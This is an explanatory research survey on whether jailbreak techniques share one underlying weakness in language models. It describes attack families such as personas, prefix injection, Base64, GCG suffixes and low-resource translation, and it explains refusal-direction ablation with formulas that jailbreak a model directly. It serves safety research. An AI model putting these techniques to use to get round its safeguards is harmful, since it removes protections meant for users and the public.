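# Do different jailbreak techniques exploit one shared weakness in a language model, or many?

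## What jailbreak transformations are and how a shared weakness could be recognized

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into a chat assistant in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and it picks up a lot of harmful information in the process. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Safety training, which relies on human or AI judgments of which answers are better, teaches it to refuse certain requests. If a user asks how to commit a crime, for example, the assistant gives a short apology instead of instructions. But the knowledge behind those instructions stays in the network, and a differently worded request can still bring it out.

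Such a rewording is a jailbreak. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses, write it as a function. The attacker takes a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse and applies a transformation to it:

$$P_{\text{j}} = T(P_{\text{harm}})$$

The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response to $P_{\text{j}}$ fulfills the request in $P_{\text{harm}}$. A jailbreak transformation is the rule $T$ that turns $P_{\text{harm}}$ into $P_{\text{j}}$, rather than any single prompt. An attacker can apply the same translation or fictional frame to hundreds of requests, so it makes sense to ask whether two transformations work for the same reason.

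### The attack families

Transformations of one kind make up an attack family. Sorted by what the attacker changes, the main ones are these:

- Persona and role-play: the attacker wraps the request in a character or a story in which answering it would be normal.
- Style and format demands: the request stays readable, but the attacker dictates the form of the answer, for instance by banning apologies or asking for structured data. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) deals with an extreme case, a demand that the model answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter.
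- Persuasion: the attacker argues for the request. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, describe one method that automates this by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of harmful requests and persuasive rewrites.
- Ciphers and translation: the attacker encodes the request, or puts it into a language with little training text.
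- Optimized suffixes: an algorithm appends a string of tokens and keeps swapping them for others that make a willing answer more likely. The best-known algorithm is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), and its suffixes look like gibberish.
- Prefilled answers: the attacker writes the first words of the model's own answer and lets the model carry on from there.
- Many-turn conversations: the attacker approaches the harmful request gradually, over several exchanges. Safety data consists mostly of short, single-turn exchanges, which Xu and colleagues offer as one reason these attacks work.

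Prefilling is a borderline jailbreak transformation, since it writes the start of the model's answer and leaves the request unchanged. Xu and colleagues exclude it from their tests because they want jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behavior. It still belongs here because several other families seem to aim indirectly for the same result, an answer that starts by complying. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) points out that many jailbreaks work by getting the model to open with a willing phrase, after which it rarely refuses.

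Other papers divide jailbreaks into different numbers of types, none of which measures how many weaknesses a model has. Xu and colleagues list seven types, *JailMeter* (2026) uses an existing scheme of five, and Anwar and colleagues list three. Much of the difference comes from sorting jailbreaks by how the attacker produces the prompt, whether by hand, with another language model, or with access to the target's gradients. Sorting this way is useful for planning a test, but a persuasive paragraph is the same input to the target whether a person or a program wrote it.

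### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Much of the later work starts from the explanation in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

They call one of these competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt on which these aims conflict. In prefix injection, for example, the prompt tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, willing sentence. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written that sentence, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation given the pretraining text, so the model goes on to answer. On 32 harmful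 prompts adapted from the two companies' own adversarial testing, this worked on GPT-4 22% of the time, while a control version that asked for a plain greeting worked 6% of the time. The difference is only seven prompts against two, so it fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. A second comparison gives clearer evidence. Rules forbidding the usual phrases of refusal worked on 25% of the prompts, and the reverse of those rules worked on none.

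The other failure, mismatched generalization, occurs because pretraining is much broader than safety training, so a model can have abilities that its safety training did not cover. One example is reading Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had presumably learned to read it in pretraining and never seen a refusal to a request written in it. This ability made GPT-4 more vulnerable to the attack than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack worked on 34% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which 91% of the outcomes were unclear, mostly because the model could not follow the encoded instructions.

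Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data of these models, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by their division into competing objectives and mismatched generalization, but the two categories are not cleanly separated. *Jailbroken* classifies a ban on long words as competing objectives and a demand for an unusual output format as mismatched generalization, although both only constrain the form of the answer. Even Base64 mixes the two categories. Encoding only the request worked on 9% of the prompts and asking only for an encoded answer worked on 6%, while doing both worked on 34%. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the half-written answer itself influencing whether a refusal follows, which prefix injection also exploits.

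Peláez-González and colleagues add a third failure, lack of robustness. The safety data covers some regions of harmful text too thinly, so a small change in wording can get past the safeguard. They place optimized suffixes and automated paraphrasing in this group. A fourth group, mixed attacks, exploits two or more of the failures. Combining techniques can make them more effective. In *Jailbroken*, prefix injection alone never worked on Claude v1.3, but combining it with Base64 and a ban on refusal phrases worked on 66% of the prompts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on a similar hypothesis, that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together.

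Peláez-González and colleagues conclude from their scheme that jailbreaking is "not monolithic" and that jailbreaks come from fundamentally distinct weaknesses. This is hard to accept as a finding, because they assumed distinct categories from the start, sorted attacks into them by how each is built, and ran no experiment to test the conclusion. Their sorting is also debatable. They place prefilled answers under mismatched generalization, while *Jailbroken* places prefix injection, which asks the model to produce the same kind of opening, under competing objectives. Deciding whether these attacks exploit one weakness or two requires measurements.

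### Measuring success

The basic measure is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of attacked requests for which a judge rules that the model gave the harmful answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{n_{\text{jailbroken}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. It should see the original request, since the rewritten one may be in cipher. Xu and colleagues stress this when they define a jailbreak, but in their formula for attack success rate (ASR), the judge sees the rewritten prompt.

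The choice of judge can change the result. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report a refusal score based on stock phrases of apology and a separate safety score from a classifier that checks the answer for harmful content. The difference between these scores matters most for ciphers. When Wei and colleagues put requests into ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, they labeled 16% of GPT-4's responses as jailbroken and 62% as unclear, a label that covers misread requests and off-topic answers. A judge that only checks for apologies could count many of the unclear responses as successes.

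Two attacks with similar ASRs may exploit different vulnerabilities, as Xu and colleagues warn, and two models with the same ASR may fail on different prompts. A vulnerability profile gives more detail than an average because it lists a model's non-refusal rate for each prompt in a fixed set of jailbreak prompts.

Cross-attack generalization means that a finding about one attack on a model, such as that a certain defense stops it, also holds for other attacks on that model. Researchers usually check this with a held-out attack, which they leave out of training and use only for testing. Cross-model transfer means that a jailbreak written against one model also works on others. Xu and colleagues define the transfer ratio as $\gamma = \eta/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the attack's success rate on the model it was written against and $\eta$ is its success rate on another model.

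For defenses they use the relative drop in ASR, $(\alpha - \alpha_d)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the rate without the defense and $\alpha_d$ is the rate with it. A drop from 80% to 20% gives a score of 0.75. A model that refused everything would get the maximum score of 1, so the score means little without a measure of over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Reading and changing activations

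For each token, at each layer, a model computes an activation, a vector of numbers that later layers read and add to. Researchers commonly assume that some properties of a text correspond to directions in this space. The standard way to find one is the difference in means. Take two sets of prompts, $A$ and $B$, that differ in the property of interest, and let $h(x)$ be the activation for prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and token. Then

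$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions for $A$ and 128 harmless ones for $B$. They computed $r$ at every layer and at each formatting token after the user's instruction, then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. This gave them a refusal direction, which stops the model refusing when removed and makes it refuse when added.

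The meaning of such a vector depends on the two sets being compared. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) subtract the activations for plain requests from those for the same requests under one jailbreak transformation. The average difference is that transformation's jailbreak vector. They also compute a harmfulness direction, which separates requests that the model represents as harmful from those it represents as harmless. To do this, they pair each harmful question with a harmless rewrite that keeps most of its words.

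The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues and the harmfulness direction of Ball and colleagues both start from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so this difference alone cannot separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse.

Two operations put a direction to use. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs, and a negative multiple subtracts it. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

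$$h' = h + \alpha r \qquad\qquad h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength (not the success rate from the previous section), and $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) uses the same two formulas but disputes that a single direction fully explains refusal.

Researchers compare two jailbreak vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Ball and colleagues also test the vectors' effect by subtracting one attack's vector while the model processes another attack, to see whether the second attack still works. Their control is a random vector of the same length, because any large enough disturbance can spoil an answer.

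A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a jailbreak is about to succeed, from a model's activations without changing them. A good probe shows that the information is present in those activations, but not that the model uses it. Anwar and colleagues also caution that such results are very sensitive to the choice of dataset.

### Three meanings of "one weakness"

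A practical version of the question is whether robustness against one type of jailbreak transfers to other types, which Anwar and colleagues listed as an open question in 2024. The claim that all jailbreaks share a weakness is broader and can mean at least three things. First, all attacks might use the same entry point, so that role-play and ciphers make essentially the same change to the input. Second, they might use different entry points but all have to disable the same internal step. Third, the different entry points might have a single cause in training. The second and third can both be true.

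The most demanding of these claims is that all jailbreaks exploit one entry point. If it were right, a request that succeeds with one attack should tend to succeed with the others on the same model, and different attacks should shift activations in similar ways from early layers on. The basic defense, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that break the model and train it to behave correctly on them. Defense would then be fairly easy, because training against one family of attacks should protect against the rest. An early result in *Jailbroken* counts against this claim. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently after training aimed at harmful role-play, but for each of the 32 prompts at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

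A weaker form of the single-weakness hypothesis is still consistent with that result. Dabas et al. (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most jailbreaks recombine a common set of "adversarial skills". If so, jailbreaks would exploit a few shared weaknesses rather than one, and training a model on some attacks should help it resist a new attack to the extent that the new attack uses the same skills.

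If the shared weakness is an internal step, the clearest prediction is that restoring the step should block attacks from every family. The jailbreak vectors of different attacks should also have a component in common. The correlation between attacks could still be weak, because a developer may have closed one route to the step and left another open. For the same reason, training on examples of one attack may not help against another, while a defense that acts on the step itself should. This reading can become true by definition, because every successful jailbreak ends with the model not refusing, so the attacks will almost certainly all look alike at some late stage. For the claim to be informative, the step has to be more specific than the absence of a refusal, and restoring it has to stop the attacks without also making the model refuse harmless requests. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis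 of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) argues that there is no such step and that jailbreaks act on several stages of the model's decision process.

Different jailbreaks could still share a single cause in training. Wei and colleagues name two causes, but both trace back to adding safety training on top of much broader pretraining. Anwar and colleagues suggest more narrowly that fine-tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A shared cause in training could leave gaps in different parts of the network, so it wouldn't necessarily produce a shared pattern in activations, and closing one gap might not close another. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares patching individual attacks to "whack-a-mole", which is what one would expect if the cause remains. Changing the training method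 should help against every family of attacks at once.

This reading also predicts that models with better safety training will resist all attacks better, so correlation across models is unreliable evidence for the other two. In the tests of Xu and colleagues, the average ASR over 13 attacks ranged from 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini to 62% on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Across models that differ this much, the success rates of almost any two attacks will seem correlated, even if the attacks exploit unrelated flaws. The correlation can be absent between two individual models. An attack that uses token probabilities to search for its wording succeeded 99% of the time on DeepSeek-v3 and never on Qwen2.5-Max, while a many-turn attack succeeded about 70% of the time on both.

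## The case for one shared weakness

The best-supported of the three possible meanings of "one weakness" is a shared internal step. On this view, attacks as different as a persona and a string of gibberish both lower a signal that has to be high for the model to refuse. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of this claim in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, writing that attacks share "a universal mechanism". If they are right, a new jailbreak is usually a new way of lowering a known signal.

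### One direction controls refusal

The idea goes back to Arditi and colleagues, who looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one in each. In one test, they removed the direction from the models' activations at every layer and token while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The models normally refused nearly all of these instructions, but with the direction removed they refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. In the opposite test, adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues therefore call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

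This intervention erases one of the thousands of dimensions in a model's activations. It jailbreaks the model without changing the prompt, which raises the possibility that rewording a prompt works by indirectly erasing the same dimension.

Arditi and colleagues checked this for just one optimized suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests normally produced activations with a high value along the refusal direction, and adding a random suffix of the same length left that value high. The optimized suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless instructions. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the optimized suffix.

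One suffix on one small model is weak evidence for a claim about jailbreaks in general. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) adds evidence from newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. According to that paper, GCG suffixes take over the representation of the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. Arditi and colleagues had extracted their refusal directions from these same tokens, so the two accounts are consistent. But both are about optimized suffixes, and a suffix found by gradient search could easily work differently from a role-play prompt that a person wrote.

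### Four attacks compared with the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues tested several kinds of attack, on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They chose four that produce their prompts in very different ways:

- GCG searches for a suffix using the model's gradients.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly until the target answers.
- AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful candidates.
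- HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of templates that people wrote by hand and that circulated publicly.

They applied each attack to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for automated attacks, and kept only the attacked prompts that succeeded according to HarmBench's own classifier. For each attack $A$ and each layer, they then computed a jailbreak vector from the activations at the last token of the user's turn:

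$$s_A = \frac{1}{|D_A|}\sum_{x \in D_A} h(A(x)) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_A|}\sum_{x \in D_A} h(x)$$

Here $D_A$ is the set of requests on which the attack worked, and $A(x)$ is the attacked version of request $x$. The refusal direction $r$ came from separate data, 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmless ones. If attacks work by lowering the refusal signal, $s_A$ should point the opposite way from $r$, which they measured with the cosine similarity

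$$\cos(s_A, -r) = \frac{-\,s_A \cdot r}{\lVert s_A \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

The researchers randomly split their harmful and harmless prompts into two groups and used the difference between the groups' averages as a baseline for the attack shifts.

All four attacks scored well above the baseline on all three models. The plotted similarities reach about 0.5 on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and about 0.8 on Gemma-7B. The alignment appears at every layer except the earliest. When Yu and colleagues projected the activations onto two dimensions, the attacked prompts moved closer to the cluster of harmless instructions as they passed through the upper layers.

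These similarities are high for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular, but they are still far from 1. The square of the cosine gives the share of a shift's squared length that lies along a direction, so at a cosine of 0.5 the refusal direction accounts for a quarter of it. Some of the other three quarters is bound to be irrelevant, since an attacked prompt is longer than the original and contains other material. The cosine can't show which part of the shift makes the attack work.

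Some of the averages may also be based on few prompts. In a later run on a partly different set of 400 requests, AutoDAN succeeded about 2% of the time on Llama-3-8B. A similar rate here would leave about eight prompts to average for that attack on that model.

### Restoring the signal

Yu and colleagues then ran an experiment that separates the refusal direction from the rest of the shift. They took the successful attack prompts, ran them again, and reset the activations along the refusal direction to their average value before the attack. Everything else that the attack had changed stayed changed. The operation is ablation with one added term:

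$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r} + c\,\hat{r}$$

where $c$ is the average of $h(x) \cdot \hat{r}$ over the original harmful requests. If an attack works mainly through some other part of the shift, it should survive this.

Before restoration, the four attacks had success rates as high as roughly 70%. Yu and colleagues report that restoration "effectively disables all attacks" on all three models, although they plot the success rates as bars without giving the values. This is the strongest single result in favor of a shared weakness, because the same one-dimensional correction stopped four attacks that have little in common as text.

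To check whether the correction stopped the models from answering ordinary requests, Yu and colleagues ran the restored models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which rates answers to open-ended questions on a ten-point scale. MMLU scores fell by less than one percentage point on every model. MT-Bench scores fell slightly on Llama-3-8B (7.24 to 7.07) and Mistral-7B (7.02 to 6.97), and rose on Gemma-7B (6.60 to 6.74). A model that refused ordinary requests could not have kept these scores, so the correction does not simply make the models refuse every prompt. But neither test contains many harmless requests that sound dangerous, which an overcautious model would refuse first. Yu and colleagues used such requests to evaluate their defense, but they don't report results on them for the restoration test.

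The same formula can simulate an attack. Setting $c$ to the average for harmless instructions makes a harmful request look harmless along the refusal direction and changes nothing else. Yu and colleagues added the $c$ term because plain ablation, which sets the value along that direction to zero, made Llama-3-8B perform much worse in early trials. On that model, harmless instructions are not centered near zero along the direction, so setting the value to zero may not stop the model from refusing and can push its activations outside their normal range. Arditi and colleagues did not have this problem, perhaps because harmless instructions are close to zero on Gemma 2B, one of their models.

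Used this way, the formula succeeded more often than any of the four text attacks. The table gives success rates averaged over three automated judges, on 400 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, another set of harmful instructions.

| Model | No attack | Best of the four text attacks | Refusal direction set to harmless level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | 30% (PAIR) | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 41% | 77% (AutoDAN) | 86% |
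| Gemma-7B | 29% | 61% (GCG) | 93% |

We would expect this if text attacks only partly lower the refusal signal and the direct intervention lowers it completely. Under the direct intervention, Llama-3-8B also often opened with a friendly or willing sentence, as it does under GCG, and then gave the harmful answer. Prefix injection and prefilled answers are meant to produce the same kind of opening, so the drop in the refusal signal and the willing first sentence may be the same event, observed inside the model and in its output.

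The Llama-3-8B figure fits the theory less well. With the refusal direction at its harmless level, the model still gave no harmful answer to 47% of the requests. Some of those responses may have been poor answers rather than refusals, but the model may also have other safeguards that do not depend on this direction.

Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst change an attacker could make to the activations. They compared it with 99 random vectors and ranked each by how far it shifted the model from refusing toward answering willingly. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is a weak test, since a random vector in such a large space will have almost no overlap with anything that matters for refusal. A vector optimized to break the model would have been a stronger comparison. The result still motivated their defense,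 which trains a model to refuse even with the direction removed and makes most of the attacks less successful.

*HARC* (2026), a more recent paper, complicates the idea of one signal. It measures a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction separately while the model reads the prompt, and finds three different patterns. DAN, a well-known persona jailbreak, suppresses refusal and leaves harmfulness intact. PAIR pushes harmfulness below zero while the refusal direction is active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppresses both.

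The PAIR result seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR pushes activations backward along the refusal direction. Most likely, the two papers measure different things. The direction Yu and colleagues use, like the one Arditi and colleagues use, probably combines recognizing harm with deciding to refuse, so a drop in either would appear as a drop in the combined signal. All three attacks in *HARC* suppress at least one of these two signals, so a looser version of the shared-weakness claim still holds.

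### Canceling one jailbreak with another's vector

Ball and colleagues started from the attacks rather than from a refusal direction. They tested whether subtracting one attack's vector stops another attack. This test does not require assuming what the shared mechanism is.

The researchers used 26 jailbreak types (most of them from *Jailbroken*), 352 harmful requests and seven models. Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B are fairly easy to jailbreak, while Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B are much harder. For each jailbreak type that worked on a model, they built a jailbreak vector from 282 pairs of requests, using the model's activations at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer.

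On the four easier models, every jailbreak vector had a positive cosine similarity with every other, and each model's mean similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66. To check that this was not just a result of how language models arrange their activations, Ball and colleagues made two control vectors, one from translating requests into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and one from contrasting happy statements with sad ones. Both were clearly less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to each other, although the gap was smaller on MPT 7B.

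Part of the similarity could reflect longer and more demanding prompts, since almost every jailbreak in the set wraps the request in extra instructions and neither control does. The 26 types offered better controls, including one that reverses the rules against refusal phrases and one that has the model begin with a plain greeting. Both closely resemble effective jailbreaks in wording and length but work much less often.

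The steering experiment is more convincing. For each jailbreak type, Ball and colleagues picked 20 successful prompts that they had not used to build that type's vector, so the starting success rate was 100%. They then tested the jailbreak vectors and the random control vector one at a time, subtracting the vector at every token while the model answered.

| Model | Jailbreak types used | Still successful after subtracting a jailbreak vector | Still successful after subtracting a random vector |
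|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13 | 0–13% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13 | 0–14% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 12 | 0–1% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 14 | 0–11% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 0% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0–5% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 9–18% | 57% |

The ranges give the lowest and highest averages among the vectors for each model. Even the weakest jailbreak vector did much better than the random one. With a jailbreak vector, the model usually refused outright, but with a random vector it sometimes gave an answer that strayed from the question. In one case, the random vector stopped every attack of one type on Vicuna 13B only because the model output nothing but a line break.

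On both Vicuna models and on Qwen, subtracting the GCG vector stopped every tested example of every other jailbreak type. Subtracting the other vectors worked nearly as well against GCG, with at most 15% of its prompts still succeeding. This is the most surprising result in the set, because GCG suffixes are unreadable and specific to each prompt, and have no obvious similarity to a villainous persona or a demand for a poem.

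The averages hide some pairs of jailbreaks where the vector for one was less effective against the other. On MPT 7B, 55% of prompts that restrict punctuation and word length still worked against the vector for a jailbreak that requests an encyclopedia article, compared with 80% against the random vector. The encyclopedia vector helped, but much less than one would expect if the two jailbreaks relied on exactly the same mechanism.

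Ball and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests. On the four easier models, 27% to 93% of the requests then succeeded, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 0% to 19% with random vectors. Because the jailbreak vectors can both cause and prevent jailbreaks, they must contain at least some of what makes the jailbreaks work.

On Qwen, subtracting the vectors at other layers near the middle of the network (15 and 25 out of 40) also removed most of the attacks' success. Subtracting them at layer 4 did hardly better than subtracting a random vector. This fits a shared step in the middle of the network better than a shared entry point, which would make the attacks look alike in the early layers. The evidence isn't decisive, because steering of any kind tends to work poorly that early.

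Subtracting jailbreak vectors also lowered MMLU accuracy, by at most 2.8 percentage points on the Vicuna models and MPT 7B, by up to 5 on the Llama models, and by 16 on Qwen, where almost no attacks still worked. Steering that lowers accuracy by 16 points may be disrupting more than the jailbreak mechanism, so the near-zero attack success rates on Qwen are weaker evidence than the slightly higher rates on Vicuna.

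### What the shared component might be

The obvious candidate for a shared weakness is that jailbreaks weaken the model's representation of harm. In Ball and colleagues' study, the jailbreak vectors point partly away from the harmfulness direction on all the models that are easier to jailbreak except MPT 7B. The harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction is also lower for successful jailbreaks than for the same requests without a jailbreak. Yu and colleagues found something similar with different attacks and mostly different models, so it is less likely that either result comes from one choice of data.

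But the size of the drop doesn't predict success. The two jailbreaks that lowered the harmfulness signal most, which hide the request among innocent writing tasks, were not the most successful. On Qwen, an evil-persona jailbreak lowered the signal comparatively little but worked about 96% of the time. Removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors made them worse at canceling other attacks but left them nearly as similar to one another as before. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the harmfulness signal is central and mostly shared, but not the whole mechanism. That seems right, and it is a weaker claim than the "universal mechanism" of Yu and colleagues.

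The choice of attacks further limits the result. Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and ROT13 encodings, many-turn conversations, and jailbreaks that need control of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They also built vectors only from jailbreaks that worked, which excluded several more ways of disguising a request. Dropping the vowels or swapping letters for symbols succeeded less than 20% of the time on every model, and Italian translation succeeded at most 22% of the time. The remaining jailbreaks were mainly personas, demands about format and style, instructions not to refuse, and GCG. A few types that split, abbreviate or partly translate the request also worked on individual models.

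The 26 jailbreak types in the study include few working examples of mismatched generalization, where the model can read the request but its safety training never covered requests in that form. These attacks are the most likely to have a different mechanism. The Llama results cover even fewer types, only two or three. One of these combines a fictional frame, rules against refusing and an optimized suffix, so it overlaps with the others by design.

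### The same direction in other languages

Translation is one disguise with evidence behind it. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Thai and Yoruba. They extracted a refusal direction from the English prompts alone and ablated it while models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families answered 572 harmful prompts in each language.

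Compliance rose substantially in every language on every model. Ablating a direction taken from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect, raising compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all the languages on the three models tested. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. Adding a direction instead of ablating it cut compliance to zero for most languages on Gemma-2-9B.

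The models seem to have one refusal signal that does not depend on the language or script of the request, which supports the shared-weakness position. Safety training is mostly in English, and a model could instead have learned a separate habit of refusing in each language, or a habit tied to particular English words.

Yoruba is the exception. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with 2% in English. On Gemma-2-9B, ablating the English direction raised Yoruba compliance from 57% to 87%, so the direction has some influence in Yoruba. Adding the direction lowered Yoruba compliance only to 28%, while compliance in most other languages fell to zero.

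Translation jailbreaks also seem to depend on a common shift in the model's activations. Wang and colleagues compared the harmful prompts that got through with those that the model refused, and took the average difference between their activations. When they added this vector to the activations for refused prompts, 20% to 70% of those prompts got through. When they subtracted it from the activations for prompts that had got through, the model refused nearly all of them. This partly fills the gap that Ball and colleagues left, but Wang and colleagues did not test their vector on role-play or suffix attacks, so the link between translation and the other families remains indirect.

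Translation weakens the refusal signal somewhat differently from a GCG suffix. Wang and colleagues argue that in many languages the model separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly, so the signal never becomes strong. In support of this, the harmful prompts that got through lay between the harmful and harmless clusters. Their numerical measure of separation is weaker evidence. On Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba has a higher score than German (0.32 against 0.22), yet the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. They attribute this to the score favoring compact clusters. That may be right, but it means the score can provide little support for their explanation.

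*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reaches a similar view after testing 18 languages on three models. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain translation worked about 8% of the time for languages with plenty of training text, such as Spanish and Chinese, and more than 70% of the time for languages with less. The paper's measurements suggest that requests in languages with less training text activate the refusal direction too weakly to trigger a refusal, leaving the refusal mechanism "intact but untriggered". Writing a request phonetically in a different script seems to disrupt an earlier step, because the model's representation of the harm breaks down before it can feed into refusal. In both cases the refusal signal is too weak, as the shared-weakness position predicts, but strengthening the refusal direction would not repair the step that failed to activate it.

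## The case for many distinct weaknesses

Two attacks can both leave the refusal signal too low but work in different ways. One may hide what the request is about, while another starts the answer before the model can refuse. On the many-weaknesses view, these differences matter more than the shared result. What makes a prompt succeed depends on the attack, so no single reading of the activations should explain every success. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* calls jailbreak robustness a "multi-mechanism safety problem" because, in its account, some attacks get the model to imitate a pattern of behavior, some disguise the intent of the request, and optimized prompts steer the choice of the next words. These categories mostly describe how people build the attacks, but the view can also be tested. If it is right, a probe trained to detect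 success on some attacks should fail on others.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests and included each request in its original form, for a total of 10,800 prompts. The attacks cover personas, prefix injection, format demands, encodings such as Base64, fake example dialogues and GCG suffixes. They ran the prompts on five open chat models and used HarmBench's classifier to label whether each response fulfilled the request.

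| Model | Median ASR | Highest ASR | Most successful attack | Probe accuracy on known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 35% | Encyclopedia article | At least 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 40% | Developer-mode persona | Over 80% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% | 14% | Prefix injection | Over 80% |
| Ministral-8B | 26% | Over 90% | Amoral-advisor persona | Over 80% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | Over 60% | Prefix injection | At least 70% |

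The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers, before the model had written anything. Kirch and colleagues compared a linear probe with two non-linear ones, a small neural network with one hidden layer and a small transformer. They trained the probes on 80% of a dataset with equal numbers of successes and failures and tested them on the rest, with every attack type in both parts. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the accuracies in the table show that the activations contain information about whether an attack of a type seen in training will work.

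To test probes on unfamiliar attacks, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. Mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and only a small share of the probes exceeded 80%. Accuracy on the held-out attack often fell below chance, which means that the patterns learned from the other nine were misleading. This was true of both linear and non-linear probes. The exception was Ministral-8B, which they describe as a model without safety fine-tuning. All three kinds of probe did consistently better on it. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit "distinct, non-overlapping" features of prompts.

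That conclusion goes further than the result. A probe can do well on known attacks by recognizing which attack is in use and predicting its usual outcome, without detecting success itself. The table shows how much outcomes vary between attacks. Kirch and colleagues describe balancing successes and failures in the dataset as a whole, which leaves this shortcut open. The shortcut would be useless on an attack the probe had never seen, and it could easily push accuracy below chance even if all ten attacks worked the same way inside the model.

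The probes also had few successful attacks to learn from on the models that were harder to jailbreak. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack worked on about 42 of the 300 requests (14%), and the probe had to find a pattern in activations with 3,072 dimensions. Far more attacks worked on Ministral-8B, so the probes may have generalized better there because they had more examples, rather than because the model lacked safety training.

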